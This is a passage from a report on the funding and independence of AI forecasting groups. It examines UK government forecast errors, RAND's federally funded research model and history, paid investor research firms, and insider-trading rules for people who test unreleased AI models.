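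The department was arguing for intervention and had a forecast showing a shortage. Nothing suggests that it asked McKinsey to find one, and the annex says that the projections are uncertain and not a final government view. But a department that has already decided to publish a plan needs evidence by the publication date, and it has little use for a study that concludes the question needs another year of research.

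The annex also included a forecast of greenhouse gas emissions that turned out to be badly wrong. In July 2025 the department's highest estimate for 2035 was 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* pointed out that emissions that low would require almost completely carbon-free electricity. It calculated that 11.2 gigawatts of data centres would emit about 2 million tonnes a year even if gas supplied only 5% of their power.

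A simpler check uses the government's own target for the grid, 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Data centres of that size running all year would use about 98 terawatt-hours. At the target rate, they would emit about 4.9 million tonnes, roughly 35 times the department's highest estimate.

In April 2026 the department replaced the figure with a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years. *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026) reported a hundredfold increase, but the old figure covered only one year. Spread evenly over ten years, the new upper figure is 12.3 million tonnes a year, about 87 times the old one.

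DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) said the department had updated the text to reflect new analysis and kept its work under routine review. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* called the old figure a miscalculation and reported that the department had taken down the original text. New analysis may well have played a part, but the department should have explained such a large error more plainly, because anyone who had used the old figure needed to know that it had been unsound from the start.

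The corrected text still projects that AI computing in Britain could consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. That can't be right, because the upper figure is more than all the rain that falls on the country in a typical year. The department probably meant litres, which would make both figures a thousand times too high.

Outsiders also can't easily tell who was responsible for the mistakes. The figures for computing demand came from McKinsey's model. An analyst on loan from the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics helped build the emissions model inside the department, which kept responsibility for the results. A forecasting group that lends staff in this way could be associated with numbers it never had the chance to approve. Still, outsiders could find these errors only because the department had published its figures. If the department had shared them only in a private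 briefing, the emissions estimate might have continued to inform policy.

Officials also want figures they can use in a speech or a budget. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 put AI's benefit to the British economy at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the figure came from a 2023 report the consultancy Public First wrote for Google (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The government's own later estimate was £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central figure of £120 billion.

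The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and Public First had said AI could create that much value only "under the right conditions". But a company that sells AI had paid for the number, and the government then put it in a national plan, where many readers would have taken it for an official estimate. Even the newer central figure doesn't convey the full range, which extends £65 billion below it but only £20 billion above it.

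Epoch has a better way to give officials a usable number. It says it might estimate how many developers a rule based on computing power would cover, and point out that keeping that number small means raising the threshold. This helps officials write the rule without Epoch having to recommend one.

A group can also lose a government client because of an election, a spending cut or a new minister, whatever the client thought of its forecasts. RAND's platform could have closed for any of these reasons or for none of them. A group that loses a contract this way may wrongly conclude that its findings offended someone and write more cautiously for the next client. It may also try to predict which topics the next government will want to hear about.

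Government users may also give forecasts a smaller role than forecasters hope for. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to intelligence agencies' existing methods, not a replacement. If agencies use forecasts this way, analysts can easily add a probability that supports their judgment to a report and leave out one that contradicts it.

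### Whether governments are safer clients than AI companies

The usual argument for government clients, that they don't sell AI and so have no product for a forecast to promote, holds for IARPA's tournament and mostly holds for an agency that wants early warning of a threat. It's much weaker for a department responsible for economic growth. In the foreword to the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promotes AI, buys it, pays for forecasts of it and houses the institute that tests it.

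The European Commission has a similar mix of roles. It enforces the AI Act, and in June 2026 it also chose a group of companies and researchers to build an open-source European model (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). If that model becomes powerful enough, the AI Office may have to assess it with tests its contractors wrote. Those contractors would then be judging a project their client had publicly backed.

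Government departments at least have different interests. A growth department may like a forecast of huge benefits, while a security agency may find a forecast of serious threats more useful when it asks for money. A group that works for both is less likely to become biased in one direction than a group that works only for AI companies, nearly all of which gain if people expect rapid progress. This protection disappears if one department supplies most of the contracts.

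Governments are also easier to question than companies. Narayan revealed the source of the £400 billion because an opposition MP had asked for the evidence in Parliament, where ministers are expected to answer. Nobody could have made OpenAI explain its part in FrontierMath that way. But the MP could ask about the figure because it was already public. MPs can't ask about a forecast if nobody outside the department knows it exists. Epoch AI gives consulting for governments on sensitive topics as its example of work it can't always publish.

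## RAND and similar institutes as a model

RAND has earned most of its income from US government contracts since it became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and it says most of its research is unclassified and free to read. An AI forecasting group that wants both to have paying clients and to publish could reasonably take it as a model. But RAND's position depends on an unusual arrangement. It runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research bodies that an outside organisation operates for a federal agency under a long-term agreement. For the researchers, this funding is more like a renewable grant than a series of commissions.

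### How the FFRDC arrangement works

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how agencies set up such centres in *Federal Research* (2019). The agency signs a sponsoring agreement, lasting at most five years at a time, with the organisation that will run the centre. The agreement sets the centre's mission and the subjects in which it must keep expertise. The agency then awards the contract without competition. Before renewing the agreement, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and how well the centre has served it. Some of these relationships go back to the Second World War.

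Offices within the sponsoring agency propose studies, and the sponsor checks that each one suits the research centre. Some of the work can also come as a yearly programme. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a one-year order called "Rand Fy25 Core Plan", worth up to $31.7 million, under the contract for Project AIR FORCE, RAND's research centre for the Air Force. A yearly plan gives researchers a chance to argue for questions that no office has asked, which is hard when each study needs its own buyer.

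The centre also sees sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor wouldn't. In return, the Pentagon bars its centres from commercial work and generally from bidding against other organisations for contracts. The Army gave RAND one study of long-term budgets partly because the work required knowledge of Army planning scenarios, which a company could have used to win other contracts.

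An AI company might likewise show more to a group that promised not to work for its rivals. Epoch AI could hardly make that promise, since it sells to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR could make it more easily, because it sells nothing to any of them.

Congress limits how much the Pentagon can use its centres. In fiscal year 2018 it allowed 1,125 staff-years for the five centres that mainly produce studies, and officials there have told GAO that demand across all the Pentagon's centres is well above the limits. Congress introduced the limits for other reasons, but they may protect the centres' independence, because a centre with other clients waiting can risk disappointing one of them. The AI companies' new auditors, by contrast, will have only six buyers and no others waiting.

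Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reported that the Pentagon had awarded RAND's National Defense Research Institute an order worth up to $452.5 million, about 20 times Epoch's grant of October 2026. The Pentagon committed no money at the time of the award.

### Where RAND's money comes from

RAND's *How We're Funded* gives revenue of $469.7 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, after subtracting subcontracts and research that RAND started itself:

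| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 334.2 | 71.2% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| US state and local governments | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Universities and other nonprofits | 12.1 | 2.6% |
| Foreign governments and international organisations | 11.8 | 2.5% |
| Private sector | 2.9 | 0.6% |
| Other | 3.5 | 0.7% |

RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Its largest federal source, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, provides 17.5% of its funding. RAND's income is less diversified than it looks, because most of these clients get their budgets from Congress and a change of government can affect them all at once. Health research gives RAND some protection against a cut in defence studies, but much less against a general cut in federal research.

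Private clients provide a tiny share of RAND's income. RAND's *Services & Impact* says it advises companies particularly where their concerns overlap with public policy. The institute's list of private clients with at least $100,000 of active work includes Microsoft's Dutch arm, but none of the AI developers that have hired Epoch. RAND's record is therefore good evidence about relying on government money, but almost none about relying on fees from AI companies.

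RAND could spend at most $35.4 million as it liked in the same year, or 6.5% of its total spending. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which count revenue on a different basis, show $96.7 million in contributions, with $24.7 million classed as free of donor restrictions. That $24.7 million is an upper limit, because the category includes restricted gifts that RAND spent within the year. The other $10.7 million came from funds that RAND's board controls. In the year before, the same two sources came to about $12.2 million, or 2.6% of spending.

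Epoch has about a hundredth of RAND's budget, but it gets most of its grants as general support, so it probably has more freedom than RAND to choose its questions. RAND says requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. It uses gifts and its endowment to fund work too new or too urgent to have found a client.

The Pentagon contracts support some independent work. Reports from RAND's self-initiated research list donors and provisions for independent research in those contracts as funding sources. HigherGov lists a separate order for Project AIR FORCE, labelled "Need for Fee 2025". Such fees typically cover costs that the government won't reimburse, and may leave a little for the institute's own projects. A nonprofit that copied the Pentagon's terms would have steady work but probably little profit to spend on public research.

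RAND's reserves probably matter more for its independence than these fees do. It had $251 million in net assets without donor restrictions, about three times the yearly income from its largest line of federal funding, although part of that is in buildings. RAND could therefore lose a major client and still have time to find others. Its size doesn't seem to reduce its overheads much. RAND spent 26 cents on management and fundraising for every dollar it spent on research, compared with 28 cents at Rethink Priorities.

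### Peer review, publication and conflict screening

RAND has experts inside and outside the organisation review its research. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) also calls for quality checks when a project starts and while it is under way. The early check is arguably the most useful for commissioned forecasts, because reviewers of a finished report rarely object that the client left out a question. In the invented Harrow Valley Power example, a reviewer at the first meeting could still ask why the company hasn't asked how much of the load could move elsewhere.

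RTI International, an institute similar to RAND, has a publishing arm called RTI Press. It requires at least two formal reviews of most publications, drawing on internal and external experts, and one review of a short brief (RTI Press, 2024).

RAND treats publishing as part of its mission and, by its own count, has published more than 20,000 products since 1946. RAND's *Research Integrity* also commits RAND to disclosing who paid for published research. Readers can't learn from those disclosures about studies that never came out, which may be secret, unfinished or merely unwelcome. A yearly count of unpublished studies, with the reason for each, would help inform readers while revealing very little.

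The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed. RAND told GAO that it screens staff for each new project, because employees don't know at the start of a year what they will work on. One employee who inherited shares during a project sold them. Another, whose spouse worked commercially in the same area, left the project. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which runs another of the Pentagon's study centres, may waive a conflict if the stake in a company is below $15,000.

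RAND has to follow stricter rules for research funded by US health agencies. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) sets the threshold for shares at $5,000, covers spouses and other household members, and requires a new check every quarter. If RAND discovers that someone failed to disclose an interest, it has 120 days to determine whether the research was biased, and must tell the agency if it was. Most conflict policies only remove the person and don't require a review of their past work.

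This screening doesn't address RAND's dependence on its sponsors. An analyst with $20,000 in an aircraft company's shares would have to declare them, but every analyst on an Air Force study works for an institute that received $55.7 million from the Air Force that year. Standards of conduct are supposed to keep this dependence from influencing research. CNA, which runs the Navy's centre, commits its researchers to being "uninfluenced by what a client would like to hear", but screening software can't check whether they are.

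### What outside reviews found

GAO's 2019 review covered the five study and analysis centres, three of which RAND runs. According to the review, the Pentagon spent roughly $400 million a year on them in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, though the detailed figures rise from about $320 million to about $380 million. The centres started around 600 projects a year, 93% of them at the Pentagon's request.

The Pentagon gave GAO examples of studies that had proved useful. The Air Force credited one on aircraft maintenance with helping it save up to $300 million a year. But neither the Pentagon nor the centres' main sponsors tracked whether anyone followed the centres' recommendations. For one five-year review, the Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an official told GAO that RAND itself had collected those examples. As with FRI's confidential cases, readers can learn little from a list of successes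 about how often the work made a difference.

The yearly reviews rely heavily on questionnaires to the offices that ordered the studies. These offices can judge whether a study arrived on time and answered the question, but they are less suited to judging whether it was right, especially if it criticised them. If a centre warns an office that its weapon will cost twice as much as planned, the office may give the centre a poor mark that year, and nobody raises the mark later when the costs double. AI forecasting groups could improve on this because many of their forecasts come with dates, so readers can check them against what happened.

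Older reviews raised concerns about conflicts of interest and weak competition. In 2006 IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, resigned over his seat on the board of a company that supplied parts for the F-22 fighter, which IDA had been studying. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had broken IDA's conflict rules but hadn't affected the study. GAO's earlier *Federal Research* report (2008) found that the Defense and Energy departments had specific rules on personal conflicts of interest among staff at their centres, while some other agencies left more to the centres themselves. By 2019 all five study centres had conflict-of-interest policies, though GAO mostly described them and didn't test how well they worked.

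In a 1997 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, said the Pentagon should define more narrowly which work needed a special relationship with a centre and open more of the rest to competition. That would save money if ordinary firms could do the work as well. But it would also make centres worry more about their next contract, which could reduce the independence that justified the special relationship.

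A newer RAND study, *Performance Management and Assessment of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Greenfield, Evans and colleagues, 2022), found that researchers had written comparatively little about how to assess such centres. It recommended grading the centres consistently, without a bias towards high or low marks, and using objective evidence. The advice is sensible, but RAND has an obvious interest in how agencies grade its work.

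### The bomber bases and the Viet Cong interviews

Two episodes from RAND's early decades show how differently the same kind of relationship can turn out.

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to build and maintain overseas bomber bases as cheaply as possible. Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966) describes how the logician Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues changed the question. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the bombers' flights but let Soviet aircraft reach the bombers with little warning. The team therefore compared basing plans by the cost of having enough bombers left after a surprise attack. On that measure, keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling did much better than the existing plan.

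The team gave more than 90 briefings, many of them to hostile officers, before its main report came out in 1954. The Air Force accepted much of the advice. RAND may not deserve all the credit, because the bomber command had its own reasons for wanting to operate from bases in the United States.

RAND's broad, continuing contract to study air warfare let Wohlstetter's team spend many months on a problem that nobody had asked it to study. The team also had access to the Air Force's own data. A consultant paid a fixed fee to study construction costs would probably have studied only those costs.

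RAND's finding was also fairly safe for the Air Force, because being told that its bombers were in the wrong place is easier to accept than being told that it had too many. The report was secret, so outsiders couldn't have known if the Air Force had ignored it. The case is good evidence that a contract researcher can reject a client's question, but weaker evidence that it can publish a conclusion that threatens the client's budget.

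RAND's research in Vietnam went worse. From 1964, its teams interviewed prisoners and defectors to find out for the Pentagon what motivated the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. Mai Elliott, an interviewer on the project, tells the story in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, found that the guerrillas were disciplined and believed in their cause. Leon Gouré then took over the project and shifted its focus to the effects of military operations, especially air power. He reported that bombing was damaging the guerrillas' morale, and senior officials welcomed his briefings.

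Leon Gouré's colleagues at RAND thought he was picking the evidence that suited the Air Force. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, valued the Air Force's support highly. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read interviews from Gouré's Vietnam project and concluded that the enemy wasn't close to breaking. The course of the war supported Kellen's conclusion.

Gouré may have believed everything he wrote. Defectors are more likely than other soldiers to have lost heart, so anyone who relied on them could honestly have overestimated how demoralised the guerrillas were. Officials gave the optimistic researcher more attention and the project more money, which rewarded optimism without anyone having to ask for it, much as Harrow Valley would rehire whichever forecaster predicted the highest demand.

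RAND had able critics on its staff, but they didn't prevent this. Internal disagreement corrects a report only if someone with authority makes the author answer it, and here RAND's president was on the author's side. Wartime secrecy also kept out critics who didn't depend on RAND for their salaries. To its credit, RAND later published Elliott's history, but only 35 years after the war ended.

### RAND's own AI forecasts

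RAND forecasts AI's growth much as Epoch does. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim extrapolated growth in the supply of AI chips and in the computing power used for training. They estimated that the world's AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027, and that a single training run could need 8 gigawatts in one place by 2030.

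The second figure falls within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch estimated with EPRI. It's mildly reassuring that a study with no electricity industry client reached a similar result. But both studies started from similar trends in training computing, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

Philanthropy, as well as contracts, funded RAND's AI research and supplied much of the early money. Some of it came from Open Philanthropy, which also supports Epoch. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), he divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Matheny previously worked at IARPA, where he helped start the forecasting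 tournament that Tetlock's team won. RAND also lists Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, among donors who gave for particular purposes.

RAND's funding from donors also drew criticism. In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, in a year when Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million. Critics saw this as a foundation worried about catastrophic risk buying influence over policy. RAND said its advice was independent.

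A month later, RAND published an experiment in which teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with the chatbots of the time than with the internet alone. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the result didn't support the fears of a donor alarmed about AI, so its publication is some evidence that RAND doesn't simply write what its donors expect.

RAND needed gifts to enter this field despite having hundreds of clients and decades of experience selling research, so a small group probably can't expect contracts to pay for work on its newest questions.

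### What a smaller group could copy

A group of 30 to 100 people could adopt RAND's peer review without much trouble. If it finished 13 commissioned projects a year and, for each, paid two outside reviewers $1,000 a day for two days, the reviews would cost $52,000 a year, about 1% of what Epoch spent in 2025. Finding independent reviewers would be harder, because the people who understand AI forecasts well tend to know one another, and many have worked for the same companies or taken money from the same foundation. Adding an electricity planner or an economist from outside the field would help. Work that a retainer client wants within 24 hours can't go through this process, so the group should label it as not peer reviewed.

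The group could also publish its work by default, as Epoch already does. The group would need to be willing to turn down some clients, which is easier if it has savings. At Epoch's spending per employee, a group of 50 costs about $12 million a year, so six months of reserves would be $6 million. A one-time donation of that amount might do more for the group's independence than the same sum spread over several research projects.

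Having several sponsors helps a group most when their budgets don't rise and fall together. The example of RAND's federal clients suggests that having many sponsors isn't enough. A British ministry, an American utility and a foundation would probably protect a group better than six offices of one government.

RAND's size is harder to copy. When CNA found that an employee's spouse worked for the Navy, it moved the employee to another project. A group with only three people who can test advanced models may have nobody else to take over, so it would have to accept the conflict of interest or give up the project. Few small groups have staff with security clearances, and even fewer have other cleared staff who could review their work.

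Long-term sponsorship is the hardest part of this model to copy. In 2019 US agencies sponsored only 42 federally funded research and development centers, and a group can't create one by finding more customers. It needs an agency willing to commit for years, share its data and keep paying when it dislikes a result. For most AI forecasting groups, the closest substitute today is a multi-year grant for general support.

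## Paid AI analysis for investors

Hedge funds and other investors buy AI research, and many mainly want to know something before other people do. That is hard to reconcile with publishing forecasts free to everyone at once. RAND's record offers no evidence of what happens when clients buy research to trade on it, because less than 1% of its income comes from companies.

### Four products and their prices

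SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers AI chips, data centres and the companies that buy them. Its newsletter has free and paid tiers and carries a long article about every two weeks. Professional investors can subscribe to Core Research, which provides weekly and one-off reports. Customers can also license any of fourteen industry models, most of which come as spreadsheets with dashboards. According to SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions*, one model tracks more than six thousand data centres using permits, property records and satellite images, and another forecasts shipments of individual AI chips to 2030.

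Artificial Analysis tests AI models and the companies that host them, and sells the detailed data. Large customers also get a forecast of supply and demand for computing power. According to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with the founders, the firm also runs private tests for AI companies. Some of its customers therefore make the products it ranks. The firm promises in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that no provider can pay for a result, a change of method or a listing. It also tests some services through accounts that don't carry its name, so that a provider can't give it a better version than ordinary users get. Published notes on the interview, also titled *Artificial Analysis*, call this a "mystery shopper" policy.

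Epoch AI's retainer clients send it questions over Slack, according to *Researcher, Consultations*, a 2025 Epoch job advertisement. They might ask whether a developer's claim about its training costs is credible. Within days of a major model release, Epoch also briefs clients on whether the model is ahead of the trend. Its named investor clients are Bridgewater's AIA Labs, the AI arm of a large hedge fund, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which belongs to a venture capital firm but invests in listed companies. Sequoia commissioned research on how fast developers are scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers.

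An expert network sells hours of a specialist's time. It might find a chip engineer, arrange a call with a fund and pay the engineer a fee. Some of the best public evidence on prices comes from Primary Global Research, a firm whose experts ended up in court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2011) gives the firm's fees and revenue.

| Product | Buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|
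| SemiAnalysis: Core Research and models | Investors, chip makers, cloud companies, government agencies | On request |
| Artificial Analysis: Pro | Individuals and small organisations | $417 a month per user |
| Artificial Analysis: Enterprise | Organisations with at least 150 employees | On request |
| Epoch AI: retainer | Bridgewater, Sequoia, the EU AI Office | On request |
| Primary Global Research: expert calls, 2007–2009 | Hedge funds and other investors | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for many clients; $150 to $1,000 an hour to the expert |

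A thousand users paying $417 a month would bring in about $5 million a year, as much as Epoch spent in 2025. Losing any one of them wouldn't threaten the budget, but people who can't pay wouldn't get the data.

### Why a head start conflicts with free publication

SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* says that news about chips travels from the supply chain to Wall Street, and promises to put subscribers "at the second stop, not the last". Good Judgment tells financial firms that its forecasters sometimes find the likely outcome "hundreds of days earlier than other forecasters". If a group publishes the same forecast for free on the same day, its clients lose this advantage, so they would prefer the group to publish later or not at all.

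Investors also want forecasts that differ from the market's. If share prices already reflect an expectation that AI chip sales will grow by 40%, a forecast of 40% gives a fund nothing to trade on, even if it proves right. Public readers may find the confirmation useful, but a fund is more likely to renew with an analyst who forecast 60%. The higher forecast could reflect new information or a larger mistake.

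An analyst may forecast 60% when the market price implies 40%. If the two are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 50%. A fund may still prefer to hear 60%, because it can do the averaging itself and wants to know what the analyst adds. But if the group publishes the 60% without explaining that it leaves out the market's forecast, the public gets a more extreme forecast than the evidence supports.

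Some investors would pay extra for exclusive access to an analysis, but Epoch AI's standard terms don't offer it. Under the *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, Epoch owns the work and the client gets only a "non-exclusive" right to use it internally, so Epoch can publish the same analysis or sell it to someone else. The client also needs permission to quote any of it publicly, which makes it harder for a fund to publicise only the findings that help its investments. However, individual contracts can add restrictions, and owning an analysis doesn't oblige Epoch to publish it.

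### A chip forecast delivered a week early

Calder Memory is an invented, listed company that makes memory for AI chips. Investors expect the industry to ship 10 million AI chips next year. A forecasting group studies building permits and satellite images of data centres and concludes that the number will be 12 million. Each chip needs $4,000 of memory, and Calder supplies a quarter of it:

- Calder's AI sales at 10 million chips: 10 million × $4,000 × 25% = $10 billion
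- Calder's AI sales at 12 million chips: 12 million × $4,000 × 25% = $12 billion

Investors expect another $10 billion from Calder's other products, so its total sales would be 10% higher than they think. The calculation is crude, but SemiAnalysis advertises that customers can use its chip data to estimate suppliers' revenue in much the same way.

The group sends the forecast to a hedge fund a week before publishing it. During that week, the fund buys $200 million of Calder's shares. Other investors only partly believe the published forecast, and the price rises by 3%. The fund sells and makes $6 million before costs, more than Epoch spent in 2025.

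A nonprofit's report would rarely move a share price by 3%, but a 0.3% rise would still make the fund $600,000, several times what it might have paid for the report. Much of this money would come from investors who sold Calder's shares at the old price during the week, possibly including a pension fund that relies on the group's free reports.

Once a client is paying to see forecasts a week before the public, the group has a reason to extend the delay to two weeks. It would also earn the most by delaying its most surprising forecasts, which are the ones the public most needs.

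Clients have paid for a very short head start on university research. In 2013 the news company Thomson Reuters was paying the University of Michigan for the right to distribute the university's survey of consumer confidence, and sent subscribers the results five minutes before the public saw them. Some clients paid more to get them two seconds before other subscribers. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second service that July, during an investigation by New York's attorney general, but kept sending subscribers the results five minutes early.

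A group can avoid this by publishing to everyone at once and charging for follow-up work. A fund might pay for an hour with the analyst, or for a new estimate of Calder's sales under tighter export rules. Much of Epoch's consulting seems to be this kind of help. But when a client asks a question Epoch has never studied, the client gets a forecast that nobody else has. Epoch could limit this head start by promising to publish any important new estimate within, say, two weeks of giving it to a client.

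### The expert-network prosecutions

Selling the Calder forecast early would probably be legal in the United States, because the group used public evidence and hadn't promised anyone that it would keep its conclusion secret. Investors don't have to share what they know. A fund can count the lorries leaving a factory and trade on the number, even if nobody else has counted them.

When the SEC announced its first charges in the Primary Global Research case, it said that investors may buy expert advice but may not trade on material non-public information that someone obtained "in violation of a duty to keep that information confidential" (SEC, 2011). Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

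The case was one of many that US authorities brought over leaks to hedge funds between about 2009 and 2013. Primary Global Research introduced funds to technology company employees who also worked as consultants. A manager at the chip maker AMD allegedly disclosed its revenue and profit margins before the company published them. A consultant with contacts at another chip maker, Marvell, allegedly gave selected clients that company's unreleased results.

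The closest parallel to someone who knows how many chips an AI company is ordering is a manager at Dell. He negotiated with Dell's hard drive suppliers, so he knew what Dell would buy and at what price. According to the SEC, he passed the information to funds that used it to trade in the suppliers' shares as well as Dell's. He received about $145,000 for his calls. In July 2011 a court ordered him to pay $151,848.50, including interest, and barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC, 2011).

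The four consultants named in the complaint received roughly $490,000 between them, while the traders made, or avoided losing, about $30 million. An expert paid a few hundred dollars for an hour's call may not realise how much the information is worth to the person listening.

Primary Global Research stated on its website that it forbade experts to disclose confidential information. The SEC alleged that employees nevertheless looked for experts who would break this rule, assured them that nobody would record their calls and offered them pseudonyms. One employee explained "fast money" as "get info and trade on it that day". Juries convicted an executive of the firm and the Marvell consultant in 2011.

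A later case is even closer to AI testing. In 2012 the SEC charged the neurologist Sidney Gilman, who chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, and the fund manager Mathew Martoma. Gilman had met Martoma through an expert network and gave him the trial's disappointing results before the drug companies announced them. Martoma's firm made or avoided losing about $276 million, and a jury convicted Martoma in 2014. The firm's parent company, SAC Capital, had agreed in November 2013 to plead guilty to insider trading.

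### When knowledge of an unreleased model counts

An AI researcher who tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position as Gilman. Whether the results are material depends on how likely they are to matter and how much. If a tester learns of a 40% chance of a delay that would cut the developer's share price by 10%, the expected fall is 4%, which would be hard to dismiss as unimportant. If the developer belongs to a huge company whose shares would fall by only 0.5%, the expected fall is 0.2%, and the information probably isn't material. This calculation is only a guide, because courts don't apply a fixed percentage.

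The tester might also know something important about another company, since a remarkable new model could hurt a rival's shares or help a chip supplier's. In 2024 a jury found a drug-company employee liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold. An AI developer's secrets can matter even if it isn't listed, because its suppliers and rivals may be and because the law also covers sales of private shares.

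A company's trading rules may apply to outside researchers as well as employees. Wilson Sonsini's *Insider Trading Policies* (2025), a law firm's survey of Silicon Valley's largest public companies, found that 88% of the companies' policies covered contractors or other service providers.

| What the researcher knows | Could trading on it be illegal? |
|---|---|
| A forecast of the next model's abilities, made from public data | Normally no |
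| A confidential test score close to what investors expect | Probably not, though a contract may still forbid it |
| A confidential test showing that a major release will probably slip by six months | Yes, if the delay would matter to investors |
| An AI company's confidential plan to halve its chip orders | Yes, including trades in the supplier's shares |
| The contents of an employer's market-moving forecast before publication | Yes, if the employer hasn't allowed it |

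The last row applies even when every fact in the forecast is public. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who had told brokers what his columns would contain. The court treated the publication plans as the newspaper's property. Prosecutors could make a similar argument if an analyst secretly bought Calder's shares the night before the forecast came out. Yet the group itself could probably sell the forecast to a fund a week earlier, because it would be permitting the use of its own work, even though the two cases would look the same to the people selling Calder's shares.

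Analysts can still draw an important conclusion from many small facts, including a few that aren't public, as long as no nonpublic fact is material by itself. Much legitimate research on chip supply works this way. The practice becomes risky when most of the conclusion comes from one person's leak.

Epoch has to be particularly careful because it sometimes tests models before release and also advises investors. When it tested GPT-5.4 early, its staff had information that a fund on retainer would have wanted. The consultation terms mainly cover the opposite risk, by forbidding clients to tell Epoch anything material and non-public about themselves or their affiliates. Epoch's duty to keep a developer's results secret presumably comes from its agreement with that developer. The simplest precaution would be to bar anyone who has seen an unreleased model from answering investors' questions until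 the model is public.

### Epoch's investments and analysts' own trades

Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Epoch says on its website that any gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI advances quickly, AI forecasts become more important and the shares will probably have risen, so Epoch can afford more research.

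For example, a group with $10 million in savings might hold $2 million in AI stocks. At Epoch's average spending per employee, the group could pay for about eight more years of one person's work if the stocks doubled, and about four fewer if they halved.

Epoch has a conflict of interest because it gains when people expect AI to grow quickly, and its forecasts help form those expectations, but the direct incentive is small. If a report raised the price of every AI stock by 0.1%, the group in the example would gain $2,000, much less than it could earn from one satisfied client. It would probably lose more than that if people doubted its motives.

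Epoch's investments in AI stocks also leave it short of money if those stocks crash. Some of its donors, who include the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, may have less to give at the same time. A crash could also be when the public most needs a sober forecast. A broad index fund would still contain plenty of AI companies, but nobody could accuse Epoch of having picked them. If Epoch doesn't switch to one, it could at least publish how much of its money is in AI stocks.

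SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* set fairly strict rules for individual analysts. The firm monitors its employees' trading accounts and restricts trading in hundreds of AI and semiconductor securities, plus any others featured prominently in recent or forthcoming articles. Another version of the page, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, adds that employees need approval for every trade. A supervisor with a securities licence checks research for institutional investors before it goes out. SemiAnalysis isn't a member of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, so it has adopted these rules voluntarily.

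In *Policy Change* (2026), Tae Kim, who writes a newsletter about AI and chips, says he will allow himself to buy individual US technology stocks and will disclose his holdings in each article. He had avoided these stocks, as he had in his previous journalism jobs, and missed large gains on companies he had recommended. He thinks readers will find the change useful "as a measure of conviction". They may, but he also profits if an article persuades them to buy. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise for a columnist with opinions about shares, but it suits a forecasting group less well because readers expect the group's numbers to be neutral.

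Under Epoch's terms, clients promise not to share inside information, and Epoch's staff can rely on that promise when "making any investment decisions". If a client breaks it and Epoch or an employee faces legal trouble as a result, the client has to cover the cost. This protects the staff financially, but it wouldn't reassure a reader who wondered whether an analyst owned the shares in question. SemiAnalysis's approach addresses that concern directly.

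A firm can have conflicts of interest even if it restricts its employees' trades. SemiAnalysis agreed in 2026 to a research partnership with Tema ETFs, which issues investment funds, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. If SemiAnalysis's pay depends on the size of those funds, it will earn more when semiconductor shares rise. Cloud and AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, have also donated more than $50 million of hardware for its public InferenceX benchmark, according to Long Yue's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. If donors disliked the results and withdrew their support, SemiAnalysis couldn't easily replace that equipment.

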